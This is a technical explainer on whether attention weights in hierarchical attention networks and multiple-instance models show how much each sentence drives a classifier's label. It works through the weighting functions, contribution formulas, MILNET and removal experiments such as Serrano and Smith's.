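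Multiplying a sentence's weight by L, the number of sentences in the document, expresses it as a multiple of the uniform share. This adjusts for the sentence count, but the result still depends on how the other sentences score. The multiple equals exp(s_i) divided by the average of exp(s) over the document, so a mediocre sentence among poor ones can have a high multiple. The multiple also can't exceed L, so it can go higher in long documents. It is a fair measure of whether a sentence stands out in its own document, but a poor way to compare the importance of sentences from different reviews.

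Scores are better suited to the second question, provided they come from the same trained network, since separately trained networks don't share a common scale. Sun and Lu argue that a word's score measures its importance across the whole corpus, while its weight measures its importance only within one text. They worked mainly with a model that has no encoder, where a word has the same score in every text. In a HAN, a sentence's score also depends on its neighbours, so comparing two scores means comparing two sentences in context.

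Fixed cut-offs have the same problem. In *Pruning and Sparsemax Methods for Hierarchical Attention Networks*, Ribeiro, Felisberto and Neto (2020) describe a HAN that deletes every word or sentence with a weight below 0.05 and rescales the remaining weights. With 21 equal weights, each is below 0.05, so nothing is left to rescale. They encountered undefined values during training and attributed them to a software fault, but deleting everything would also produce undefined values.

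### Temperature, sparsemax and sigmoids

Functions other than the softmax can turn scores into weights. The table shows the weights that some of them give for the same four scores. The last column gives the first sentence's weight when the document also includes the six sentences with score 0.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Total | Sentence 1 of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
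| Softmax | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Softmax, temperature 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Sparsemax | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Independent sigmoids | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 2.78 | 0.82 |

A network trained with a different function would learn different scores, so the table compares the functions and not the networks.

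Temperature is a number that divides every score before the softmax. A lower temperature makes the weights more uneven and a higher one makes them more equal, but their ranking stays the same. A HAN has no temperature setting, but doubling every number in u_s has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. The contrast in a coloured document therefore depends partly on how long u_s became in training, and it is a poor guide to accuracy. Sun and Lu's word-level classifier labelled 89.2% of film reviews correctly when they divided the scores by 10, and 89.3% when they divided them by 10,000, which makes the weights almost equal.

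Some newer models adjust the temperature to the input length, n. *TabICLv2* (2026), on a model for tabular data, discusses a method that multiplies the scores by s log n, where s is a learned number. If every other item scores g below the top item, each has n^(−sg) times the top item's weight. Together they have less than n^(1−sg) times that weight, a limit that doesn't grow with n as long as sg is at least 1. Other researchers have proposed scaling by anything from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right rule depends on how many items score close to the top. Too much contrast is also a problem. *SSA* (2025) describes attention collapsing onto a single token with a very large score, whether or not that token is relevant. All of this work is about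 attention inside Transformers, not sentence weights.

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced, can give weights of exactly zero. It subtracts one threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The work lies in finding the threshold that makes the results sum to one:

1. Sort the scores: 1.5, 1, 1, 0.
2. Go down the list and keep the k-th score if 1 + k × that score is greater than the sum of the first k scores. The first three pass (2.5 > 1.5, 3 > 2.5 and 4 > 3.5). The fourth fails, because 1 is less than 3.5.
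3. Add up the scores kept, subtract one and divide by how many there are: (3.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.83.
4. Subtract 0.83 from every score and replace negatives with zero. This gives 0.67, 0.17, 0 and 0.17.

The six extra sentences also fall below the threshold, so they don't reduce the first sentence's weight. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that, for sparsemax and a family of related functions, an added item doesn't change the existing weights if its score is low enough, whereas under softmax it always lowers them. But sparsemax weights still sum to one, adding a constant to every score doesn't change them, and if all the sentences in a document are equally useless, they get equal weights. A sentence also gets all the weight if its score is at least 1 higher than the next.

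Independent sigmoids compute each weight from that sentence's score alone, as 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a document with no evidence can have weights near zero throughout. The level of the scores now matters, and subtracting 3 from each would cut the first weight from 0.82 to 0.18. But the weights no longer have a fixed total. They sum to 2.78 for the four sentences and 5.78 for the ten, so longer documents tend to have larger vectors. Dividing by the total would fix that, but each weight would again depend on the other sentences' scores.

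A sigmoid near 1 doesn't necessarily mean "relevant" either. A sigmoid has a meaning of its own only if training gives it its own target. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) trained a model to choose among answer options, with a score for each that measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". If two options score −3 and −8, a softmax gives the first over 99%, although the model favours "no" for both. A sigmoid gives it 0.05, which seems to reflect its low score better. But in the version that divides each sigmoid by their total, even the correct option had an average sigmoid of only 0.049, because training had only pushed its score above the others.

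### Do sparse weights explain better?

Martins and Astudillo say that sparsemax gives a "more interpretable selection". They tested it on word attention, in a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It was about as accurate as softmax (82.2% against 82.1%), while independent sigmoids reached 80.8%, slightly less than the network without attention. Their evidence for interpretability is four examples, each with a few highlighted words. For "A boy is riding an animal", the highlighted words are "rides on" and "camel", from the longer sentence. The selection is short and plausible, but the examples can't show that the network's answer depended on it.

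*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats explanation as communication. An explainer passes a few words from the text to a simple second classifier, which tries to predict the first classifier's output. Selecting the words by attention worked better than selecting them by gradients or by deleting words, and the paper proposes sparse attention to build the selection into the first classifier. This is a useful test of whether the words are informative, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since anyone who receives the word "delicious" will guess a good rating, whatever the first classifier used.

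In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) compared word weights with two estimates of influence: how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On IMDB film reviews, with a recurrent encoder, switching from softmax to sparsemax raised the rank correlation between the weights and the output's sensitivity to the encoder's internal vectors from 0.77 to 0.98, but lowered the correlation with its sensitivity to the words themselves from 0.36 to 0.31. Some of the rise is automatic, because a vector with zero weight drops out of the average and can hardly affect the output. The word it came from can still affect the output through its neighbours' vectors.

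The results are less uniform than the paper's conclusion suggests. With a Transformer encoder, the correlation between weights and sensitivity to words fell on all three datasets, but with the recurrent encoder it rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on a set of short film-review sentences. Meister and colleagues also say that influence spreads over more words as attention gets sparser. However, they report a negative correlation and state that a larger setting means more sparsity, which together seem to imply the opposite. The results still support the narrower finding that sparse weights did not reliably point to a small set of influential words.

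More recent work also makes attention sparse inside the encoder, where the mixing happens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small Transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the sparse one attends to the digits it has to add, and then to the carried digit only when there is one. This pattern is easy to interpret because the steps of addition are well known, while rating a restaurant has no comparable procedure. Still, limiting the mixing addresses the cause that Meister and colleagues identified, while changing only the last step does not.

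There is much less evidence at the sentence level. Ribeiro and colleagues used sparsemax at both levels of a HAN and trained it on IMDB reviews. Accuracy was 85.6%, against 87.1% with softmax and 87.0% with the 0.05 cut-off. They measured only accuracy, so it is not known whether a HAN's sparse sentence weights explain its decisions any better. A zero weight does guarantee that the sentence's own vector is absent from the document vector, but the sentence encoder may already have copied some of the sentence's content into the neighbouring vectors.

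## What does a weight say about a sentence's effect on the label?

A sentence weight is a share of the document vector, but people who look at highlights want to know about the label. The network gets from the document vector to the label in its last layer. In a HAN, the class score for label c is w_c · v + b_c, where w_c is the label's row of learned numbers and b_c is a constant. Because v is the weighted sum of the sentence vectors, the score is also a sum over sentences:

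class score = Σ_i α_i (w_c · h_i) + b_c

A sentence's value for label c is w_c · h_i. Each sentence contributes its weight times its value, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score. The weight is never negative, but the value can be positive, negative or zero.

A highlight shows only the weight, which is one of the two factors in the formula for a sentence's contribution. The weight leaves out the sign and size of the value, and it is the same for every label. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, 2018) proposed this kind of pooling for collections of images and nevertheless claimed that it gives "insight into the contribution of each instance to the bag label", where the bag is the collection and the instances are its items. Yang and colleagues had already made much the same claim about sentences.

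### Sign, size and label

The missing sign matters most when a document contains evidence both for and against a label. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in networks that diagnose cancer from microscope slides and weight small patches of each slide. A network may give a large weight to benign tissue that looks like cancer because the tissue is strong evidence against cancer, but a heatmap highlights it just as it would a tumour.

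Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show the same thing for words. They applied several explanation methods to one prediction of a sentiment classifier. All of them picked out the word "questionable", but only two showed that it counted against a positive label. The attention weights couldn't show this, and they alone ranked "popular" first. Sun and Lu avoid the confusion by tracking two numbers for each word, an attention score and a polarity score.

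*CAR-MIL* measures this problem on collections of handwritten digits. The label depends on whether a collection contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, so each digit's true effect on the label is known. An ordinary attention network separated the classes almost perfectly, and its weights were good at finding the digits that supported a label, scoring 86.8 out of 100. To find the digits that counted against a label, the test ranked all the digits from lowest weight to highest. The average of the two scores was only 53.1, which implies about 19 for the opposing digits. This makes sense because a low weight tends to mean that a digit is irrelevant, not that it counts against the label.

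The size of a value depends on the sentence vector's length and direction. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that when two vectors have the same weight, the longer one contributes more to the sum. *Contribution Weights* (2026) adds that the angles between the vectors matter too, since vectors that point the same way reinforce each other. For a class score, the relevant angle is the one between the sentence vector and w_c. A long sentence vector at right angles to w_c has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the score for that label even with a weight of 0.9, and nothing in training discourages this.

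Yang and colleagues wrote of their zebra example that "detection happens before the selection of the topic". They presented this as a strength, and for accuracy it may be one. But it also means that a sentence gets a single weight for all ten topics, although it has a different value for each topic and so contributes differently to each. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives another example with digits. Attention correctly identified the 9s as important, but only a separate method could show that they supported class two and counted against class zero.

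Label-wise attention gives each label its own weights, so it solves this last problem but not the other two. A sentence that rules out acidosis could still get a large weight for the label "acidosis".

### What happens when a sentence is dropped

The dependence claim is about what the network would do without the sentence. Suppose the network drops the vector h_j and everything else stays the same. The remaining weights have to sum to one again, so the softmax in effect divides each of them by 1 − α_j. The new document vector is:

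v′ = (v − α_j h_j) / (1 − α_j)

Subtracting the old vector v and taking the dot product with w_c gives the change in the class score:

change = α_j / (1 − α_j) × w_c · (v − h_j)

The constant b_c cancels out, and the effect of dropping a sentence depends on the difference between its value and the document's average value, w_c · v. If a heavily weighted sentence has a value close to that average, dropping it changes little. If every sentence has the same value, dropping any one changes nothing, even if its weight is 0.9. The scallops review may be close to this case.

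The four-sentence example from earlier shows how much a sentence's weight can differ from its effect on the label. Suppose there are two labels, and a score above zero means "positive". The score has no constant term, and the four sentences have values of 0.5, 3.0, 0 and −2.0.

| | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score without this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.42 |
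| Sentence 2 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.747 | −0.39 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.25 | −2.0 | −0.498 | 1.27 |
| Document | 1.00 | | 0.454 | |

The document scores 0.45, so the label is positive. Sentence 1 would be the darkest on the screen, but dropping it only lowers the score to 0.42 because its value of 0.5 is so close to the average. Dropping sentence 2 lowers the score to −0.39, a decision flip. Sentence 4 has the same weight as sentence 2, so a user would see both in the same shade of red, but dropping sentence 4 raises the score to 1.27.

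Dropping sentence 3 raises the score to 0.50, even though its value is zero. Lopardo and colleagues note that when a vector's value is zero, its weight has no influence, whatever its size. That is true of the sentence's contribution, but sentence 3 also took up 9% of the weight, which diluted the other three. Dropping it changes the score slightly more than dropping sentence 1 does, so by this measure the sentence with the smallest weight matters more than the one with the largest.

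Contributions are a better guide than weights to whether dropping a sentence flips the label. If the model has no constant, dropping a sentence flips a positive label exactly when the sentence's contribution is larger than the whole score. Sentence 2 contributes 0.747 to a total of 0.454, so the other contributions sum to less than zero and dropping it flips the label. If there is a constant, the same rule holds after adding the constant to every sentence's value. This gives the same score as adding the constant once, because the weights sum to one.

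*CAR-MIL* gives a version of the removal formula for small changes. Raising a sentence's attention score by a small amount d changes the class score by about α_j d times the difference between the sentence's value and the average. In the earlier example, raising sentence 1's attention score from 1.5 to 1.6 adds only 0.002 to the class score, while the same increase for sentence 2 adds about 0.06. When Lopardo and colleagues calculated how a simplified Transformer responds to small changes in a word, their result also contained the difference between a vector and the weighted average.

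With more than two labels, the classifier picks the one with the highest score, so a sentence's contribution to a single score can mislead. Suppose a sentence adds 0.2 to the score for five stars and 0.5 to the score for four stars. Its net effect is to help four stars win, even though it raises the five-star score. *CAR-MIL* compares two labels at a time, using the difference between the sentence's values for them. By this measure, a sentence may matter a lot for the choice between four and five stars but hardly at all for the choice between one and five.

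### Dropping a vector is not deleting a sentence

In a HAN, the sentence encoder has already mixed information between sentences, so the vector h_2 may depend partly on sentence 1. The contribution formula still attributes all of h_2's contribution to sentence 2.

Suppose sentence 2's value would be only 1.5 without sentence 1 in the document. Dropping the vector h_1 still lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.42. But deleting the text of sentence 1 also halves sentence 2's value, so the score falls to −0.21 even if the attention scores stay the same. Deleting a sentence that seems unimportant under the removal formula would then flip the label. The reverse can also happen if the neighbouring vectors already contain most of the deleted sentence's information. The formula therefore can't replace experiments that delete text and rerun the trained network.

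This problem does not arise when the network encodes each passage separately, as HIER-BERT does with the facts of a court case. Deleting one fact does not change the other facts' vectors or attention scores, so with a linear last layer the removal formula gives the exact effect of the deletion.

Many networks pass the document vector through several layers with non-linear steps between them. A sentence then has no fixed value, because its effect depends on what the other sentences have added to the vector. Javed and colleagues give the example of two tumour patches that each have a moderate weight but together are enough to show that a slide is malignant.

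Javed and colleagues apply the last layers to each weighted patch separately and then add up the results. Each patch gets a signed score for each label, and the patch scores for a label add up exactly to its class score. The researchers also prove that the patch scores are proportional to Shapley values, the game-theory quantities on which SHAP is based. On their pathology data, the additive networks were about as accurate as ordinary attention networks or better.

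### Pooling predictions instead of vectors

The additive design belongs to a family of methods in multiple instance learning, where collections are labelled but the items in them are not. Here, each review is a collection and its sentences are the items. A model can make a prediction for each item and then pool the predictions, instead of pooling the items' vectors and making one prediction.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which is about judging the steps in a chain of reasoning when only the final outcome has a label, describes two simple ways to pool the predictions for individual items. Averaging them treats relevant and irrelevant items alike. Taking the highest gives all the credit to one item, which can make training unstable. A weighted average is a compromise between the two.

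Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, use a weighted average in a network called MILNET. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, using only the words in that sentence.
2. A classifier turns each vector into a label distribution p_i, which is a probability for each star rating. It uses the same settings for every sentence.
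3. A pair of GRUs runs over the sentence vectors in both directions, and attention computes the weights α_i from the result, much as in a HAN.
4. The document's distribution is the weighted average p_d = Σ_i α_i p_i.

Angelidis and Lapata trained the network only on the ratings of whole reviews. Nobody told it which sentences were positive or negative.

MILNET makes each prediction before any information passes between sentences, so p_i depends only on the text of sentence i, and context affects only the weights. A HAN's class score is also a weighted average of the scores its sentence vectors would get on their own, because its last layer is linear, but those vectors already include information from other sentences.

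MILNET also turns the sentence values into probabilities before averaging them. In the four-sentence example, the probabilities of "positive" are 0.62, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.12. Their weighted average is 0.57, while the HAN's score of 0.45 corresponds to a probability of 0.61. Sentence 2 has less influence in MILNET because a probability can't go above 1, however extreme the value is.

In MILNET, a sentence's weight limits its effect on the probability of a label. If MILNET drops sentence j and the other weights keep their proportions, the probability changes by α_j times the difference between the other sentences' average probability and sentence j's own. That difference is at most 1, so the change is at most α_j, or five percentage points for a sentence with a weight of 0.05. A HAN has no such limit. A sentence with the same weight and a value of −20 lowers the class score by 1, which is enough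 to move the probability from 62% to 38%.

In MILNET, a small weight implies a small effect as long as the other weights keep their proportions. Deleting a piece of text would shift those proportions somewhat, since the GRUs read the whole review. A large weight makes a large effect possible but does not guarantee it.

### Polarity and gated polarity

To rank sentences from negative to positive, Angelidis and Lapata reduce each distribution to one number, the polarity. They assign the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to the ratings from one to five stars, then average these values, weighted by the sentence's probabilities. If a sentence has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for one to five stars, its polarity is 0.30. A polarity near zero can come either from a sentence with no opinion or from one to which the network assigns equal probabilities of one star and five stars.

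Gated polarity is the polarity multiplied by the sentence's weight. With a weight of 0.2, the sentence above has a gated polarity of 0.06. Gating moves sentences with small weights towards zero, or "neutral". It combines the amount given by the weight with the direction given by the polarity, which a highlight keeps separate.

Angelidis and Lapata compared MILNET with a version of the HAN that had the same word encoder. Because a HAN doesn't naturally predict the polarity of individual sentences, they assigned its prediction for the whole review to every sentence in it. In one four-star review, the reviewer was disappointed that the food was a little cold. The HAN gave this sentence a weight of 0.22, the largest among the sentences selected for its summary, and listed it as a positive opinion. When MILNET processed the same review clause by clause, it gave "the food was a a little cold (lukewarm)"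 a polarity of −0.10.

### How well MILNET labels sentences

To test this on a larger scale, Angelidis and Lapata built a dataset called SPOT from 100 Yelp reviews and 97 IMDB film reviews. Three crowd workers labelled each sentence as negative, neutral or positive, and the majority label was used. A fourth worker settled the few cases where all three disagreed. The workers also labelled the reviews clause by clause. SPOT contains 2,094 sentences and 4,508 clauses.

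The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three labels. The last row is for a classifier trained directly on SPOT's sentence and clause labels.

| | Yelp sentences | Yelp clauses | IMDB sentences | IMDB clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 55.33 | 51.43 | 48.47 | 49.70 |
| HAN, gated | 56.64 | 58.75 | 62.12 | 57.38 |
| MILNET | 61.41 | 59.58 | 59.99 | 57.71 |
| MILNET, gated | 63.35 | 59.85 | 63.97 | 59.87 |
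| Trained on SPOT labels | 56.18 | 59.96 | 58.32 | 62.95 |

MILNET did better than the HAN in every column, both with and without gating. Without gating, this is almost guaranteed, because the HAN gives every sentence in a review the same polarity. With gating, the gap is smaller and is statistically significant only for Yelp sentences and IMDB clauses. MILNET also beat the classifier trained on sentence labels in both sentence columns, although that classifier had only one or two thousand labelled examples and MILNET had about 250,000 rated reviews.

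The results for neutral sentences are the most informative about the weights. On Yelp sentences, gating raised the HAN's F1 for "neutral" from 4.67 to 36.60, and MILNET's from 39.61 to 44.60. The HAN's weights therefore help to separate sentences that express an opinion from sentences that don't, but they don't show which opinion a sentence expresses. MILNET gains much less from gating, presumably because its sentence predictions already contain most of that information.

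Attention also helped MILNET learn. When Angelidis and Lapata trained it with a plain average instead, F1 on Yelp sentences fell from 61.41 to 51.79. A plain average pushes the prediction for every sentence towards the rating of its review, even if the sentence isn't about quality, while attention lets the network give such sentences little weight.

The comparison is a little unfair to the HAN because Angelidis and Lapata didn't use its last layer to score each sentence vector separately. Those scores are the values in the contribution formula, and they would have given the HAN's sentences different signs. Using them might have closed part of the gap, although they would still have contained information from neighbouring sentences.

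Crowd workers also saw a review next to short summaries made of sentences or clauses that the networks had selected, and chose the best summary on each of three criteria.

| | HAN | MILNET | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences: most informative | 43.7% | 45.7% | 10.7% |
| Sentences: best at showing praise and complaints | 33.6% | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Sentences: most coherent | 43.5% | 44.6% | 11.8% |
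| Clauses: most informative | 34.2% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
| Clauses: best at showing praise and complaints | 28.0% | 61.1% | 11.0% |
| Clauses: most coherent | 48.4% | 45.0% | 6.6% |

People hardly noticed a difference with whole sentences. MILNET had a clear advantage only with clauses, and even then not in coherence. One likely reason is that sentences often mix praise and complaint. Angelidis and Lapata give the example "I didn't enjoy most of them, but the burger was brilliant", which has no single polarity but splits into a negative clause and a positive one. Summaries made of clauses are harder to read, though. When people compared MILNET's two kinds of summary directly, 70.4% found the one made of sentences more coherent and 23.7% chose the one made of clauses.

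The study measured whether the extracts made good summaries, which is closer to testing the evidence claim than the dependence claim. The argument that MILNET explains its own decisions rests on its design, because it displays the same numbers that it averages to get the label.

### What is lost when each sentence is judged alone

"It was gone in five minutes" can be praise for a dish or a complaint about the portion, depending on the surrounding sentences. MILNET can use that context to give the sentence a smaller weight, but not to change the sentence's prediction. Likewise, if the classifier takes "I don't even like scallops" for a complaint, MILNET can only reduce its weight. Yang and colleagues designed the HAN's sentence encoder to handle such cases, but the encoder also makes the HAN's weights hard to interpret.

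Some labels depend on combinations. In one of the digit tests in *CAR-MIL*, a collection is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. A classifier can't follow this rule if it gives each digit a fixed value and calls a collection positive when the values add up to more than some threshold. It would have to put {0, 1} and {2, 3} above the threshold, but not {0, 2} or {1, 3}. That is impossible because both pairs of collections contain the same four digits, so the two totals in each pair have the same sum. Legal liability can also depend on combinations, if a fact counts for one side or the other depending on what else happened.

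The results fit this argument, though not perfectly. On the consecutive-digit test, the additive network had an AUC of 81.0 (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect), ordinary attention had 85.7, and a Transformer that mixes information between items had 94.6. These scores varied a good deal between runs, so the gap between the additive network and ordinary attention may be due to chance, but the Transformer's lead over both is large. On the simpler test with 8s and 9s, the three networks were within three points of each other.

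Recent work still uses this kind of pooling, often on units other than sentences. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) applies it to time series and recommends reading ordinary attention weights as no more than "general importance", since they aren't specific to a class. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025) looks for distorted patterns of thinking in text. A language model first generates the units to be judged, each with a label and a salience score, and an attention-based classifier then combines them.

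Cadigan and colleagues' MIL-BERT uses the highest excerpt score for each label. For this to work, one or a few passages must be enough to support the label, a condition they call "signal locality". Their results on celebrities' tweets suggest that this condition matters. MIL-BERT beat the best earlier system at predicting gender (an F1 of 78.3 against 72.6) and occupation (54.9 against 51.5), which a single phrase such as "my husband" can reveal. It did worse on age (57.1 against 61.8) and fame (43.0 against 55.1), where the evidence is probably spread over many tweets.

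Taking the maximum makes the class score easy to attribute, because it equals the selected excerpt's score. Cadigan and colleagues describe the selected excerpts as guaranteed to have the most impact on the decision. But the excerpts are usually 256 tokens long and start 64 tokens apart, so each shares three quarters of its text with the next. If the selected excerpt were dropped, an overlapping one could take its place and the score might hardly change.

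A model can also label a collection of texts correctly while misjudging many of the individual texts, because only the pooled prediction has to be right. Cadigan and colleagues trained MIL-BERT to recognise the political bias of news outlets from collections of their articles, and it reached an F1 of 87 on outlets. On individual articles, its F1 was only 39, and its average error on the three-point scale from left to right was 0.69, against 0.27 for a system trained on labelled articles.

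## Does the decision change when the highly weighted sentences are removed?

For a single document, the removal formula gives the exact effect of dropping a sentence vector. How often a large weight goes with a large effect depends on what real networks have learned, so researchers have to measure it. They change something in a trained network and check whether its output changes. Their results can look contradictory, partly because they change different things.

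### Three interventions

A researcher can change the weights, drop a sentence vector, or delete the sentence's text.

| Intervention | What stays the same | What a changed label shows |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Every sentence vector | The label depended on how the network weighted the vectors |
| Drop a sentence vector | The other vectors and the ratios between their weights | The label depended on that vector |
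| Delete the sentence's text | Only the text of the other sentences | The label depended on the sentence being in the document |

Suppose a researcher swaps the attention weights of the scallops sentence and the cocktails sentence, and the network still predicts five stars. The prediction doesn't depend on which of the two sentences gets which weight, but it might still depend on either sentence, since both vectors are still in the sum.

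Removing a sentence's vector from a hierarchical attention network (HAN) can leave some of the sentence's information in the other vectors, so only deleting the text and rerunning the whole network directly tests whether the decision depends on the sentence. But the edited document may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, deleting the question "scallops?" leaves the remark that these were amazing with nothing to refer to, and the decision might change because the text is odd rather than because the evidence is missing.

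### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A decision flip is easy to understand but coarse, because a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, proposed two finer measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the network gives its original label when it reads the whole document x, and let r be the rationale:

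- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the network's confidence fell sharply when the rationale was removed. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low score means that the network's confidence is about the same with the rationale alone as with the full document. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the network's confidence rose when the rationale was removed.

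The four-sentence example from earlier shows how the two measures can disagree. The network gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.61. If each vector holds information from its own sentence only, deleting a sentence is the same as dropping its vector, and the scores are:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
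| Sentence 1 (weight 0.41) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Sentence 2 (weight 0.25) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.21 | −0.34 |

Sentence 1 scores well on sufficiency only because its value happens to be close to the document's average. Removing it changes almost nothing. The −0.34 for sentence 2 reflects the loss of the other three sentences, one of which counted against the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly concludes from experiments that sufficiency captures the effect of the text outside the rationale. It also notes that the scores can rank explanation methods but mean little in absolute terms.

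Both formulas require a definite rationale, but attention gives every sentence some weight rather than selecting particular sentences. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, average the results, and compare the average with that for randomly ranked tokens. These percentages don't suit sentences very well, because one sentence is already 11% of a nine-sentence review.

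*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same two ideas but counts decision flips instead of measuring changes in probability. It also compares methods that remove the same number of tokens. This control matters for sentences too, because removing a 40-word top sentence could have a larger effect than removing a random one such as "even." just because it is longer.

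The two measures are still in common use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them because, in an earlier comparison with four other measures, they favoured more faithful explanations and took little computation.

### A direct test of the HAN's sentence layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the sentence weights of trained HANs by setting a sentence's weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to one, and running the last layer again. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, which could distort the network's output.

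They trained a HAN on each of four datasets: topics of Yahoo Answers questions, and ratings of IMDB films, Amazon products and Yelp businesses. For every test document with more than one sentence, they dropped the sentence with the largest weight and recorded whether the label flipped. Then they restored it and did the same with another sentence chosen at random. Serrano and Smith report the following percentages of test documents:

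| | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sentences | 6.2 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Number of labels | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the top sentence flips the label | 8.7% | 12.2% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Only the random sentence flips it | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Either one flips it | 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Neither flips it | 89.6% | 84.2% | 87.1% | 87.7% |

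The weights carry information about a sentence vector's effect on the label. When exactly one of the two removals flipped the label, it was the removal of the top-weighted sentence almost nine times as often as the other removal on IMDB, and almost three times as often on Amazon. If the weights were unrelated to a vector's effect, these two outcomes would be about equally common.

Removing the vector of the most highly weighted sentence flipped the label in only 9% to 14% of documents. A user who assumes that removing the darkest highlighted sentence's vector would change the label would be wrong at least 85% of the time. Serrano and Smith call this startling, given how few sentences the documents have. It is even more surprising for the IMDB reviews, where even a change from 8 to 9 out of 10 counts as a flip.

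They also measured changes too small to flip the label, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they become more different. In the vast majority of documents, dropping the top sentence changed the output more than dropping the random one. In most of the exceptions, the two sentences had nearly equal weights. The size of the difference was less encouraging, because even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher than the random one's, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

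### Removing sentences until the label flips

If no single sentence is decisive, a few sentences together might be. Serrano and Smith therefore removed sentences in order of weight, largest first, until the label flipped. If the weights are a good guide to importance, the flip should come early. Ideally, they would have compared the result with the smallest set of sentences that flips the label, but a 16-sentence review has more than 65,000 possible subsets. Instead they compared it with three other rankings:

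- a random order
- the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the predicted label rises as a sentence's weight increases
- the gradient multiplied by the weight

The last two correspond closely to the value and the contribution of a sentence. These networks have a linear last layer, so the gradient for sentence i and predicted label c works out as:

gradient = p_c × (value of i for c − Σ_k p_k × value of i for k)

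Here p_k is the probability of label k. The factor p_c is the same for every sentence, so the gradient ranks sentences by how far their value for the winning label exceeds their average value across all labels. Multiplying the gradient by a sentence's weight gives that sentence's contribution.

Removing the highest-weighted items first often changed the label sooner than removing items in random order, but in many cases it did clearly worse than ranking by the gradient or the product. This held for networks with attention over sentences and for "flat" ones with a single layer of attention over words. Of the 16 networks of both kinds that had an encoder, ten needed fewer removals with the gradient than with the weights in over half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did. The product usually needed slightly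 fewer removals than the gradient.

The results differ when only one item is removed, and they fit the contribution formula well. Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks, including some without an encoder. In 14 of them, removing the item with the largest gradient flipped the label less often than removing the item with the largest weight. In all 24, removing the item with the largest product of gradient and weight flipped the label more often than removing the item with the largest weight.

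No ranking was very concise. In several of the networks and datasets that Serrano and Smith plotted, at least half of the documents kept their label until all or nearly all of the items were removed. An explanation that needs most of the document doesn't narrow it down to a few important items, even if it is accurate. If the last remaining vector still gave the original label, Serrano and Smith replaced it with zeros, and they excluded documents whose label never changed.

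Serrano and Smith conclude that attention predicts importance only noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They reached this conclusion with a lenient test, which checked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the last attention layer by importance and ignored what the encoders had already done to the text. But they defined importance by the winning label, so a sentence that strongly supports a losing label could have a large weight for good reason and still fail the test.

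### Why so little happens

One cause of the weak effects is redundancy. A question about basketball may mention the sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. The other cause is contextualisation. If the sentence encoder has copied information about the word "basketball" from one sentence into the vectors of its neighbours, that information remains when the original vector is dropped.

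Serrano and Smith examined contextualisation by training the same kinds of network with the usual recurrent encoder, no encoder, or a convolutional encoder that mixes in only the two nearest neighbours on each side. In the flat networks, labels flipped much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one. The difference was small in HANs, probably because two neighbours on each side already cover most of a short review. Without an encoder, the share of items they had to remove to flip the label fell sharply for both kinds of network, and ranking by weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

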